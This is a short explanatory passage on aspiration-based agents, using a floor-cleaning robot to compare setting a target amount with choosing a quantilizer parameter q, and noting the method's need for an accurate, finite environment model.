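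The target also determines the strength indirectly. If the robot could remove at most 120 grams on average, a target of 119 to 120 would force it to act almost exactly like a maximizer. People who want cleaner floors can keep raising the target, just as they can keep lowering *q*. But a target is easier to choose, because an owner can judge whether she needs 65 grams or 119, while few people could say what *q* = 0.1 means for their floor.

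The method also requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome. The model must have a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. If the model is wrong, the averages the agent calculates are wrong too. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest the agent could learn the values it needs from experience instead.
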